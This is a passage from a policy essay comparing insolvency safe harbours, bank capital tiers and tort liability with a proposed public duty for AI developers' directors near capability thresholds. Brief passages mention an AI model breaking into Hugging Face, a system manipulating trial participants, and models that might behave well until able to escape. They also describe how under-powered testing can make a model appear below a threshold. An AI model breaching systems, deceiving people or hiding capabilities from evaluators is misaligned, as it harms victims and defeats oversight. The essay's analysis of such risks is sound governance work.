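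The advisory firm Wexted described a listed manufacturer with over 1,000 employees and heavy debts that the pandemic had made worse. Wexted estimated that in a formal insolvency the secured lenders would recover about 80 cents in the dollar and the other creditors nothing. The directors instead spent about a year raising capital, cutting costs and renegotiating debts. The company survived and kept about three quarters of its staff. Wexted helped with the rescue, so its estimate is not independent.

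### Who was counting

The panel acknowledged that it had relied almost entirely on what advisers, directors and other interested parties told it. It had little choice, because companies use the safe harbour in private and most never disclose that they did. But advisers tend to remember their successes, and they have a reason to emphasise them because prospective clients may read their submissions.

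A small amount of selective reporting could produce the reported success rates, even if nobody lies. Suppose 100 companies use the safe harbour and only 50 recover. If advisers write up 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures, the panel receives 40 success stories and 5 failures, a success rate of 89%.

The companies were also not typical. They could afford advisers, and to qualify for protection they had to be nearly up to date with wages and tax filings. Many might have recovered without the safe harbour. A fair test would compare them with similar companies that did not use it, as Becker and Strömberg did with companies outside Delaware.

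The panel's three members all worked in insolvency and restructuring. One sat on ARITA's board and another had been its president. They were well qualified to understand the evidence, but most of the success stories they were judging came from their own profession.

Creditors were much less enthusiastic. Some suspected directors of using the safe harbour to keep trading for their own benefit while suppliers unknowingly extended credit to insolvent companies. They gave no specific examples, and the panel found no substantiated case of misuse. The panel thought the most dishonest directors would not bother to meet the safe harbour's conditions on wages and taxes.

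This is only mildly reassuring. No one has much reason to ask whether directors gambled if their company recovers, and if it fails, a liquidator has to find the money to investigate. Of 34 safe harbour advisers who answered one ARITA question, 26 had never seen directors rely on the protection in a later liquidation, and the panel knew of no liquidator who had gone to court over whether a plan was good enough. Misuse could have been rare, or common but undetected, and the panel recommended collecting data from administrators and liquidators so that someone could eventually tell which.

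An AI safe harbour that operated in private would have the same problem. Developers would report the risky releases that turned out well, and people reading those reports couldn't tell whether a developer had used good judgment or been lucky.

### Directors who did not respond

The ban on insolvent trading is much older than the safe harbour and is among the strictest in the world. Yet on the face of it, the ban was not stopping many people. Liquidators alleged insolvent trading in 41% of their reports to the corporate regulator in 2008–09, and in 71% by 2018–19.

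The Australian Treasury's panel warned against reading too much into these figures. They count allegations rather than findings, and liquidators may have become better at reporting. The reports also cover only companies that failed, so they leave out any directors who heeded the ban early enough to save the business. The safe harbour cannot have started the increase, which began almost a decade earlier.

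Small companies probably account for part of the problem. A quarter of ARITA's respondents said small-company directors did not know what insolvent trading was. Many of those directors had also personally guaranteed their company's debts. They already stood to lose their savings if it failed, so the threat of further liability gave them little extra reason to stop trading.

Leading AI developers are more like the large companies, since their boards have lawyers who would explain a new duty at once. But a founder with nearly everything invested in one developer is somewhat like the owner of a failing shop. If losing to competitors would already cost the founder most of a fortune, the threat of a lawsuit over how the company competed may not deter them much.

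The panel also heard that some lenders and suppliers had begun writing contracts that let them demand repayment or end the contract if directors used the safe harbour. Some boards had become reluctant to use it formally as a result. A legal trigger for AI could produce the same reaction. If investors or computing suppliers could withdraw as soon as the duty began, directors would have a financial reason to deny that a threshold was close.

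### When Australia suspended the ban

In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, Australia suspended directors' civil liability for debts their companies took on in the ordinary course of business while insolvent. The suspension lasted until the end of the year, and directors did not need a rescue plan to benefit from it.

Formal insolvencies dropped sharply, but the suspension does not fully explain the drop. The government was also subsidising wages, the tax office had largely stopped chasing debts, and banks were giving borrowers more time to repay. Some advisers were surprised that insolvencies did not jump when the suspension ended, which suggests that the other help had mattered a great deal.

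Advisers told the Australian Treasury's panel that safe harbour work fell dramatically during the suspension. ARITA's members thought that directors of smaller companies had used the time to "kick the can down the road", while some larger boards kept taking advice so that they would still have protection afterwards. We would expect this if fear of liability had been driving directors to get help. But companies supported by subsidies also had less need for rescue plans, so the panel wanted further research before anyone relied on a link between liability and advice.

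If the connection is real, it favours protection with conditions. Australian directors took advice and tried to keep up with wages and tax filings partly because the safe harbour required or rewarded it, and many stopped seeking advice when they could get protection without it. An AI developer's directors might commission better tests for the same reason. The Australian evidence doesn't show whether they would then hold back a profitable model.

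### Testing a duty on a handful of companies

If a state did impose a duty to the public on AI directors, it would be very hard to tell whether the duty worked. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and the duty cuts this to 0.5%. That would be an enormous success, yet the chance of three years without a catastrophe would rise only from 74% to 86%. Since the most likely result is the same with or without the duty, supporters would take it as proof that the duty worked, and opponents would say the duty had never been needed.

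Becker and Strömberg had thousands of companies to compare, whereas METR found only twelve AI developers with published safety frameworks. Those twelve watch each other closely, so if a duty made one of them delay a model, its rivals might slow down too, or speed up to take advantage. Either way, the rivals' behavior would no longer show what would have happened without the duty.

Researchers would have to study more ordinary behaviour, such as how much computing power a developer uses for testing, how long it waits between the first warning about a model and its release, and how often its board orders a delay. Most of this information is private. A law that created the duty could require developers to report these figures for the several years before it took effect, as a baseline. The figures would still be ambiguous, since a developer that delayed fewer models after the law changed might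 have become careless or started building safer ones.

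## How a shifting duty could encourage risk

A law that made directors answer to the public near a capability threshold could also make some of them behave worse. They might, for example, avoid finding out how close their systems were to the threshold, or rewrite the threshold. The fifth premise is that this moral hazard would be acceptable, which depends heavily on how lawmakers design the rule.

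### Shielding directors from the consequences

A safe harbour shifts risk from directors to other people. In an earlier example, a director stood to make $5 million from a launch and lose $50 million in a disaster, so launching was worthwhile only if the chance of disaster was below about 9%. If a safe harbour removed the $50 million loss, the director could expect to gain from launching unless disaster was certain.

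There is some evidence from struggling companies that managers take advantage of weaker duties. Ellias and Stark argue that managers have treated creditors much more aggressively since Delaware cut back creditors' rights in 2007. In one of their examples, the private equity owner of the casino group Caesars stripped it of its best assets. An internal presentation described this as adding to a "war chest", and a court-appointed examiner later called it a fraudulent transfer. Ellias and Stark accept that cheap credit also emboldened managers, and LSTA (2019), the trade association for the American loan market, raises the same possibility.

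Protecting directors can also be useful. Deloitte told the Australian Treasury's review panel about a company that had lost a lawsuit for more than its assets were worth. Its directors thought they could negotiate a smaller settlement, and they did so while using the safe harbour. But the creditor who carried most of the risk was part of the negotiation and could have refused. The people whom a dangerous AI system might hurt would have no such chance to refuse, so an AI safe harbour would have to protect directors only while they met conditions that someone else could check.

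### Reasons not to find out

If a duty begins when directors suspect a problem, they have a reason to avoid suspecting it. Some Australian directors avoided the safe harbour because using it meant admitting that they suspected insolvency, and they feared that a liquidator would later use the admission against them. The panel thought they were mistaken, since a liquidator would still have to prove that the company was insolvent. But it recommended letting the protection start with "financial distress", which is easier for a board to admit. Other directors carefully recorded their worries because they expected to need the evidence. Whether boards record their worries seems to depend on whether they expect the record to help them.

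Lenders made the problem worse with contracts that treated a company's use of the safe harbour as a default. The panel considered making those clauses unenforceable, or extending an existing law that stops people from ending contracts when a company enters certain insolvency procedures. It was reluctant to recommend either without more consultation, because a supplier might have to keep giving credit to a failing company. In a formal administration, the administrator is usually personally liable for new debts, but suppliers have no such assurance during a safe harbour.

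An AI law could stop investors and suppliers of computing power from withdrawing merely because the duty had begun, but let them withdraw if the developer failed to meet its safety obligations.

No AI developer seems to have been caught postponing a test to avoid the result, and the known failures are more ordinary. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. That mistake would have been a strong defence under a duty that required actual knowledge. OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a better trigger because it doesn't depend on anyone becoming suspicious.

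An innocent delay can also look the same as a self-serving one. Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, then extended the deadline to six months. It said that the extra days had improved the tests and that it wanted to avoid rushed work. This is plausible, but a company trying to put off bad news could give the same explanation. Shorter reviews attract suspicion too. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* cites reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The company's head of preparedness replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance".

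A company can also learn less by changing who measures. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

Developers sometimes voluntarily disclose worrying results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in 2025 several announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. But those announcements did not expose any director to a lawsuit under a duty to the public, and lawyers would probably have reviewed the drafts more carefully if they had.

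Judging directors by what they ought to know, as *Sequana*'s majority did for insolvency, would help. This standard works best with a fixed testing date, because a court can easily see that a board missed a deadline but would struggle to decide what a reasonable board would have suspected before then.

### Moving the line

Developers that write their own thresholds can also rewrite them, and often do. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of safety frameworks to find undisclosed changes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) tracked changes at xAI and Google DeepMind and found that some weakened a commitment without a clear explanation. The table gives examples from both studies and from Anthropic's own list of changes.

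| Developer | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A model crosses the first threshold for AI research if it "can or has been used" to speed up progress substantially | The model must have "been used" to do so |
| A developer in *Silent Revision* | No outside release of a model rated "high" risk | Release allowed if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate" or lower |
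| xAI, 2025 | Outside experts will test the safeguards | A weaker commitment, with more discretion elsewhere |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard leaves out only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state | Leaves out all sophisticated insiders |
| Anthropic, 2025 to 2026 | Threshold for AI that can fully automate entry-level AI research | Threshold for AI that can replace all its researchers and research engineers, or that doubles the pace of progress |

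Google DeepMind changed the wording of its threshold so that a model crosses it only after someone has used the model to speed up AI progress. Under the earlier wording, the model's capabilities alone could be enough. A duty tied to the new threshold would therefore begin after the acceleration it was meant to precede.

Developers were open about some of these changes. The one that relaxed its rule on "high" risk models disclosed this in its change log. Anthropic said it narrowed its security standard because the threats it had in mind did not mainly involve employees stealing a model. However, it made the change eight days before it first applied that standard to a model.

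Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it can be to distinguish a correction from a retreat. On 10 February 2026, the company said it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed the existing threshold. It replaced the whole policy two weeks later, clarified the new threshold in April and revised it again in July. Under the July version, AI can greatly speed up research without crossing the threshold, as long as overall progress is not accelerating. For example, if progress would otherwise have slowed to half its old pace and AI tools double that, the pace is the same as before and the model has not crossed the threshold.

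Anthropic's reasoning is sensible, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, not steady progress. The company has a separate threshold for sabotage by less capable systems, and in April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of its risk reports. Even so, the July change would have suited a director facing personal liability well.

OpenAI is a counterexample. It was rewriting its framework while it assessed Astra and could have redefined Critical, but it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed the threshold. The announcement had few consequences for OpenAI, though, because it declared its safeguards good enough on the same day.

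A company can also drop a promise entirely. Anthropic's original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind. According to Firstpost, the company dropped this requirement in 2026, citing "heightened competition" and weak regulation. People still argue about what the promise was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant insists that Anthropic's employees never described it as depending on what other companies did.

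A law could fix the threshold for each model on the day its training begins. The developer could tighten the threshold at any time, but could loosen it only for later models and only if a regulator agreed. Anthropic's current policy lets the company publish a change on the day it takes effect.

### Staying just under

French labour law imposes extra obligations on companies with at least 50 employees. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusually large number of companies just below that size, and a sharp drop at 50. Some had presumably stopped hiring, while others may have reported fewer staff than they had.

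A French company that really stays small may give up useful growth, but an AI developer that really keeps a model's hacking ability below a dangerous level has served the law's purpose. The danger comes from a model that only appears to be below the threshold.

Testers can make a model appear to be below a threshold without falsifying anything. Suppose a model crosses the threshold when it solves half of a set of hacking tasks, and it has an 8% chance of solving each task on any attempt. If testers allow one attempt per task, the model scores about 8%, well below the threshold. If they allow ten independent attempts, as many as a real attacker could make, its chance of solving each task at least once is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%, and it crosses the threshold. A developer could also split a dangerous ability between two products that would each pass the test alone but fail it when used together.

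Ellias and Stark describe a "cat-and-mouse game" between creditors who write careful contracts and companies whose lawyers find ways around them, and AI developers could find ways around capability thresholds too. The law should therefore require testers to try as hard as a capable attacker would, with the tools an attacker would have, and should let outsiders choose some of the tasks. Duties that increase in stages would also help, because a developer would gain less by stopping just below any one threshold.

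### Forecasts that suit the forecaster

Most leading developers have policies that let a rival's progress affect their own decisions. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as having such policies. A board that wants to continue therefore has an incentive to believe that its rivals are close behind and careless.

Forecasts can be biased even when every analyst is honest. Suppose a board asks five analysts how likely a rival is to reach the threshold within six months, and they answer 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. The average is 40%, but the board can put only the 60% report in its file. A law requiring developers to file every forecast they commission would make this much harder. A regulator could also track how accurate each company's forecasts had been. A company that had wrongly predicted a rival's breakthrough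 three times would have trouble relying on a fourth prediction.

Anthropic has made this argument harder to use. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The report must also explain what the company knows about its rivals and what it has done to encourage regulation. But all of these approvers depend on the company's own information about its rivals.

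### Insurance and indemnities

Directors rarely pay for their mistakes themselves. Companies usually agree to cover their legal costs and buy them liability insurance. Delaware even lets a company insure directors against liabilities that the company could not legally reimburse. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner searched 25 years of American cases up to 2005 and found only 13 in which outside directors of public companies had paid out of their own pockets.

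An insurer might make directors more careful by asking for test results before selling them a policy. But an insurer that has promised to pay up to $500 million loses no more in a $10 trillion disaster than in a $500 million one, so it has little reason to worry about the largest risks.

Banning insurance altogether would deter good directors. A narrower rule would let insurers pay for lawyers and for honest mistakes, but not for fixed penalties on directors who skip a required test or hide its result. Directors can avoid those penalties by following the rules, so they need insurance against them much less.

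### Expecting a rescue

Directors may also take more risk if they expect taxpayers to pay. When an Australian company goes into liquidation, a government scheme covers some of the wages and redundancy pay it owes. Wexted's manufacturer, which the safe harbour helped to survive, could have left the scheme with more than A$100 million to pay if it had failed. The government limits this problem by withdrawing the safe harbour from directors who let employees' pay fall substantially behind, and by funding liquidators' lawsuits to get money back. It recovered about A$212 million through these lawsuits between mid-2015 and mid-2021.

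A government might rescue an AI developer if the armed forces or much of the economy relied on its models. The owners of the hypothetical $400 billion developer should stop once the chance of disaster passes about 11%. If they think there is a 50% chance that the government would save the company and their shares, their expected loss in a disaster falls from $400 billion to $200 billion, and their limit rises to 50 ÷ 250, or 20%.

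The obvious remedy is a law requiring any rescue to wipe out the shareholders first and cancel executives' unpaid bonuses. Investors might not believe the law would hold, because a government in a crisis can change it. Still, having the law is better than leaving investors to guess how a rescue would treat them.

### When directors become too careful

The same duty could frighten other directors into stopping too soon. The Australian Institute of Company Directors and the Business Council of Australia told the Treasury's panel about an agricultural business with 200 to 300 employees that was running short of cash. Its directors kept it going under the safe harbour and sold it as a working business, with new money from the main creditor. People involved were sure it would otherwise have gone into administration. They had an interest in thinking so, but the main creditor had risked its own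 money on the same judgment.

Liability could also drive away good directors. Australia's government hoped the safe harbour would reassure experienced people wary of joining start-up boards. Wexted gave anecdotal evidence that the safe harbour had reassured some new directors, but the panel had no evidence about what motivates start-up founders and investors.

The directors who left might be the ones the public most needed. A seat on an AI developer's board might pay $300,000 a year and carry the risk of a $50 million judgment. A cautious candidate who puts the yearly chance of that judgment at 1% expects to lose $500,000 a year and declines. An overconfident candidate who puts it at 0.1% expects to lose $50,000 a year and accepts. The threat of liability would then favor directors who underestimate the danger.

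Careful companies could also fall behind careless ones, which is Anthropic's main objection to pausing unilaterally. Anthropic adds that a developer that fell behind could no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems. This objection is much stronger for long pauses than for short ones. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused in August and moved resources to safety. OpenAI still released Astra within weeks. A duty that usually delayed a developer by a few weeks would give a careless rival little advantage, but a delay of a year might let the rival take the lead.

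### How the remedies work together

Each remedy has a weakness that another could partly cover.

| Remedy | What it discourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A duty based on what directors ought to know | Avoiding tests and records | Judges may use hindsight |
| Outside testing | Weak tests, and models that only seem to be below the threshold | Testers may want repeat business |
| Confidential notice to a regulator | Hiding a suspicion | The regulator may be slow, or the news may leak |
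| Protection that lapses | Relying on an old plan or forecast | Deadlines may rush good work |
| Burden of proof on directors | Flattering forecasts and missing records | Boards may commission paperwork |
| Recovery of pay | Hiding bad results to earn a bonus | Does little to founders whose wealth is in shares |

Confidential notice would make it easier to admit a suspicion, but a listed company would also need to know whether it had to tell investors. Australia's stock exchange has said that companies generally don't have to disclose that they are using the safe harbour. Directors still worried about disclosure, so an AI statute should specify whether it is required.

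Outside testing also needs careful timing. Anthropic requires an outside review when a model has crossed its automated-research threshold and the public risk report leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. In the first case, it sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and asks for their comments within 30 days. OpenAI released Astra less than 30 days after its first alarm about it. A review on Anthropic's timetable could therefore arrive too late to affect a release, although Anthropic says it wants to move the review earlier. Anthropic's rule that reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company is worth copying.

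US stock exchange rules require listed companies to recover executives' bonuses after certain accounting corrections, and forbid the companies to reimburse the executives. Lawmakers could apply the same rule to a bonus earned by releasing a model whose test results the company had hidden.

Notice and outside testing also allow lighter penalties, because they make a skipped test easier to detect. If a director would make $5 million from an early launch and has a 20% chance of being caught skipping a test, the penalty must exceed $25 million to outweigh the gain. If a regulator already expects the test result, the chance of being caught might be 90%, and a $6 million penalty would be enough. The smaller penalty would do less to frighten away the cautious candidate.

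### Three weeks before a test result

A hypothetical board meets on 3 June to approve a release planned for 10 June. The full test of the model's hacking ability will not be ready until 24 June. In an early test with one attempt per task, the model scored far below the threshold, but the safety team thinks there is a 60% chance that it will cross it with ten attempts. Waiting for the result would cost the company $150 million.

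Suppose first that the duty begins only when directors know that a model has crossed a threshold the company wrote itself. The company's lawyer suggests that the safety team give its estimate orally, because a written figure might confuse people. The board changes the threshold so that abilities count only after somebody has used them in a real attack, explaining that this tracks harm more accurately. To justify releasing the model on time, it puts the most alarming of five forecasts about a rival in its file. On 24 June, the test shows that the model would have crossed the old threshold, but the duty still hasn't begun under the new one.

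Now suppose the law contains the remedies. The duty already applies, because the safety team thinks a crossing is probable and a reasonable director would have asked the team. The regulator has received a confidential notice and expects the result on 24 June. The company cannot loosen the threshold that applied when training began, and an outside laboratory is running the full test. Directors who release early must prove that doing so is safer for the public than waiting two weeks. They would lose their bonuses if they hid the result, and no insurer could pay their penalty for skipping the test.

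Waiting would be easy to justify. If a model that crosses the threshold has a 2% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, and this model has a 60% chance of crossing, the expected harm from releasing it now is 60% × 2% × $10 trillion, or $120 billion. If waiting led to safeguards that removed 1% of that harm, it would prevent $1.2 billion in expected harm, eight times what waiting would cost the company.

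The board would probably wait. If the model then turned out to be below the threshold, the duty would end and the company could release it on 25 June, having lost $150 million by waiting. The directors would remember that loss and might be less willing to wait the next time the safety team gave an estimate of 60%.

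## Regulation and liability as alternatives

The hypothetical board waited for its test result largely because a regulator was expecting to see it. A government with such a regulator could order the company to wait. If courts could make developers pay for every disaster, the owners might wait without an order. Either approach would make a directors' duty to the public less necessary.

### The case for outside rules

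*AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023), written after Sam Altman's return to OpenAI, argues that only governments can control catastrophic AI risks in the long run. According to Board Agenda, part of the argument is that once a system is uncontrollable, even a board devoted to safety will be too late to "pull the plug". Tallarita also worries that directors may see the risks much as developers do, and wants boards to have more "cognitive distance" from developers. A new legal duty would change what directors have to consider, but it would not convince them that a danger is real.

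Leo Strine, who decided *Production Resources* and later became Delaware's chief justice, also gives priority to outside rules. Shareholders are in theory paid last, after everyone with a legitimate claim, but Strine (2025) argues in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* that they often recover more than their whole investment from companies that never pay for the damage they do. His examples include tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol.

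Paying dividends makes the incentive problem worse. If the hypothetical $400 billion developer pays its shareholders $100 billion, they have only $300 billion left to lose. They would then continue until the chance of disaster reached about 14%, instead of 11%, and less money would be left to compensate victims.

Competition is the other reason for outside rules. In *Confronting AI's Ethical Mirror Test*, Strine (2025) worries that executives who want to behave well will give way when shareholders demand that they keep up with less scrupulous rivals. But he still sees a use for directors' duties. He argues that if regulation becomes less likely, it matters more that directors "shall" serve workers, customers and society as well as shareholders. Because shareholders elect the board, he would reinforce that duty with employee-elected directors or specialist committees, and with better information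 about the harm a company does.

### What directors can do sooner

The usual reply is that directors learn of a danger before regulators do and can act on it faster. Friedman calls this lag in regulation the "pacing problem". For example, a rule that required audits only above a fixed model size would miss any smaller models that new designs made dangerous.

Events in 2026 support the reply. OpenAI tightened security around Astra within about a day of deciding that it could not rule out a Critical hacking ability. Governments responded much more slowly to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disclosed it in July, the European Commission asked for information in October, and California sued in November. The comparison is a little unfair, because investigators have to establish what happened, while a company can act on a suspicion. Still, an investigation that slow could not have influenced Astra's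 release.

Learning of a danger first is useful only if directors act on it. OpenAI's critics say that staff noticed suspicious activity before the Hugging Face attack and that the company resumed its hacking tests anyway. Directors' early knowledge is therefore a good reason to place duties on them early, but not to leave the final decision with them.

The table compares a duty shift with the main alternatives.

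| Approach | Who decides | When | What they need to know | Harm too large to pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty shift | Directors, subject to a court | As a threshold approaches | Test results and the likely effect of stopping | Directors must count it |
| Bank-style tiers | A regulator with little discretion | As each tier is reached | A reliable measurement | The regulator steps in before losses outgrow the owners' stake |
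| Strict liability | A court | After the harm | Who caused it | Stops at the company's assets |
| Negligence | A court | After the harm | Who caused it, and whether they took reasonable care | Stops there too, but care can avoid liability |
| Damages for near misses | A court | After a small harm | How easily it could have been a catastrophe | Collected in advance, through smaller cases |
| Shared liability | A court, with rivals paying the excess | After the harm | Who caused it, and how risky each company is | Adds the rivals' assets |
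| Direct regulation | Officials or a legislature | Before or after the harm | Test results and incident records | Officials can forbid the activity |

### Banks that run short of capital

Bank regulation has the most developed system of thresholds. In the 1980s, American regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover. Some gambled with insured deposits, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to intervene as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what would be left for shareholders after a bank paid its debts. The law uses several measures, and this table shows the simplest, capital as a share of total assets.

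| Tier | Capital | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | Must file a plan to restore capital, and faces limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | The regulator must go further, for example by forcing a share sale or replacing directors |
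| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less, on a stricter definition | The regulator must normally take the bank over within 90 days |

A bank also may not pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised. Its directors therefore have a numerical limit to follow, whereas AWA's directors had to judge for themselves whether their company could afford its dividend.

In the last tier, regulators aim to close a bank while its owners still have something to lose. If a bank has $100 billion of assets and $2 billion of capital, the regulator can sell the assets for up to $2 billion less than their stated value and only the owners will lose money.

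The record is mixed. The economists Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found in 2001 that banks had raised their capital after the law passed without taking more credit risk to compensate. In 2011, however, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed how the system had worked during the financial crisis. It found that every bank that went through the procedure because of low capital and then failed still cost the deposit insurance fund money. These losses were about as large, relative to the banks' size, as those at failed banks that had never gone through it. Regulators told the auditors that the system had still encouraged banks to hold more capital and made closures more orderly.

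The measurement was the weak point, because measured capital often falls only after a bank has been in trouble for some time. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised when it collapsed in March 2023, after depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day. Some of its bonds had lost about $15 billion, nearly as much as its owners' entire stake, but the official capital ratio left that loss out.

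An AI regulator could use similar tiers. When testers could no longer rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, the developer would have to file a safety plan and admit outside testers. When a crossing became probable, the developer would need the regulator's consent for a larger training run. After a confirmed crossing, the regulator would have to keep the model off the market until it had approved the safeguards itself. Under these rules, OpenAI could not have declared on the same day that Astra was Critical and that it was safe enough to release.

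Compulsory action would matter for AI because a government may have its own reasons to delay. Strine described American policy in 2025 as on a "war footing", aimed at supremacy over China. Officials who want their country's developers to win might put off acting against a dangerous system, as earlier officials did with insolvent savings institutions.

Regulators who can miss a $15 billion loss in a bank's bonds can certainly miss a hidden ability in a model. Directors could help by reporting a suspected ability before a formal test confirmed it, and a duty to the public would give them a reason to do so. The duty could not replace the tiers, because what it required would still depend on the directors' own judgment.

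### Paying for the harm

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a model bill called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It would apply strict liability to developers of the most powerful AI models. Catastrophic harm would include 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. If several developers helped build the model, victims could recover the full amount from any of them. A developer could not defend itself by showing that the model acted unexpectedly.

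The bill does not apply to board members who have no day-to-day authority over AI development. An outside director who voted for a disastrous release would owe nothing under it. The bill also doesn't require developers to hold insurance or set money aside, so victims could collect only what the companies had.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan uses this limit to argue for negligence, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% chance of disaster, but one disaster would do $1 trillion of damage and the other $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it might as well choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, the safer release gives the company some chance of surviving, because a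 jury might find that it acted reasonably.

In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth $5 billion could cause $200 billion of damage and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns, calculated from those figures, show the cost of each programme plus the average loss from a disaster.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Average cost to the company under strict liability | Average cost to society |
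|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 2% | $100m | $4bn |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2.01bn |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1.05bn |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

Under strict liability, the company does best with the basic programme. Negligence would work better if courts treated the advanced programme as reasonable care. The company would then have a financial reason to choose the advanced programme, because it could spend $50 million and owe nothing after a disaster, while the basic programme would cost it $60 million.

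But society would do best with the comprehensive programme, and negligence can't secure it in this example. Even if courts required it, the company would have to spend $200 million to escape liability, whereas the basic programme would cost it only $60 million on average. Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence leaves a severe problem when damages would exceed what a company owns. Directors who had to count the whole $200 billion would have a reason to choose the comprehensive programme. A regulator could require it without relying on the directors' honesty.

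Negligence law might already achieve much of what a duty shift would, but Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, doubts that it does. After a road accident, Weil observes, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth making. If courts treat AI developers the same way, a developer that followed standard safety practices could escape liability for a model it should never have released. Ramakrishnan replies that the decision to release can itself be negligent, and cites a Pennsylvania case where the court said a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to use.

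A duty shift would make directors ask a question that, according to Weil, courts now leave out. If Ramakrishnan is right, the shift would mostly make directors ask it earlier, which would still be useful because no one can bring a negligence claim for damages until someone is hurt.

### Charging for near misses

Some harms would be too large for any company to pay for, so Weil proposes charging companies for the risk before such harm happens. If an AI system does minor damage in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company would pay for their injuries and for using a system whose tendency to deceive people might have led to something much worse.

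The method works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose the most a court could collect in one case is $20 billion, Trout's estimate of what commercial insurers could cover. Courts would then need 500 near misses for every catastrophe to collect enough to account for a $10 trillion disaster. With only ten, they could collect $200 billion. Nobody knows the true ratio, and a system that behaved well until it had a chance to escape might cause no near misses first.

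American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards ten or more times the size of the compensation would be lawful. If a near miss did $1 million of damage, a court following this guidance might award $9 million in punitive damages, but Weil's method could require $20 billion. A penalty paid to the state might avoid this limit, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

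Near-miss damages would nevertheless work well with a duty shift. Courts would need to know how dangerous the system was at the time of the near miss, and directors who had followed their duty would have the test results on file. A near miss could also trigger the duty at a company whose tests had found nothing dangerous.

### Making rivals pay

Under Friedman's proposal, other frontier developers would cover the damages that the responsible company could not pay. Each would contribute according to its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from the developer's computing power, model size and AI revenue. US bank regulators charge for deposit insurance in a similar way. Friedman expects developers to respond by sharing safety tools and agreeing to outside audits, perhaps with an exemption from competition law.

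If there were ten developers, each worth $400 billion, they could pay $4 trillion between them, or 40% of the damage from a $10 trillion disaster. The responsible company's owners could still lose no more than $400 billion, so they would be just as willing to accept an 11% chance of disaster. Any restraint would have to come from the other nine companies. Each would expect to lose up to $4 billion from a release with a 1% chance of disaster, and would have good reason to object. A careless company could also ignore a careful one's objections and ruin it.

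Making AI companies share liability for each other's disasters would help a court check a board's claim that its rivals are reckless, because each company would have a reason to collect evidence about the others. The companies might still withhold that evidence if they were all taking the same safety shortcuts.

### Between the disaster and the verdict

The threat of damages can also make a company more reckless. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has already caused enormous harm but has not yet lost in court. Such a developer may gamble on new projects, because one large success could save it and another disaster would cost it little more.

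Suppose the hypothetical $400 billion developer faces claims of $395 billion that it is nearly certain to lose. Its owners then have only $5 billion left to lose. If another system could earn them $50 billion, they would gain on average from continuing as long as the chance of disaster was below 50 ÷ 55, or about 91%. Before the lawsuit, the limit was 11%.

The duty to creditors could at most protect the first disaster's victims. A duty to the public could also cover people a second disaster might hurt. Lawmakers could let a very large pending claim trigger this duty even if the company's next model was below every capability threshold.

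Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider making directors personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had not employed independent investigators, or had omitted a precaution that a comparable developer used. These tests are much easier to apply than a general duty to weigh the public's interests. But directors would be liable only after a catastrophe, whereas a fixed penalty for not hiring the investigators could apply years earlier.

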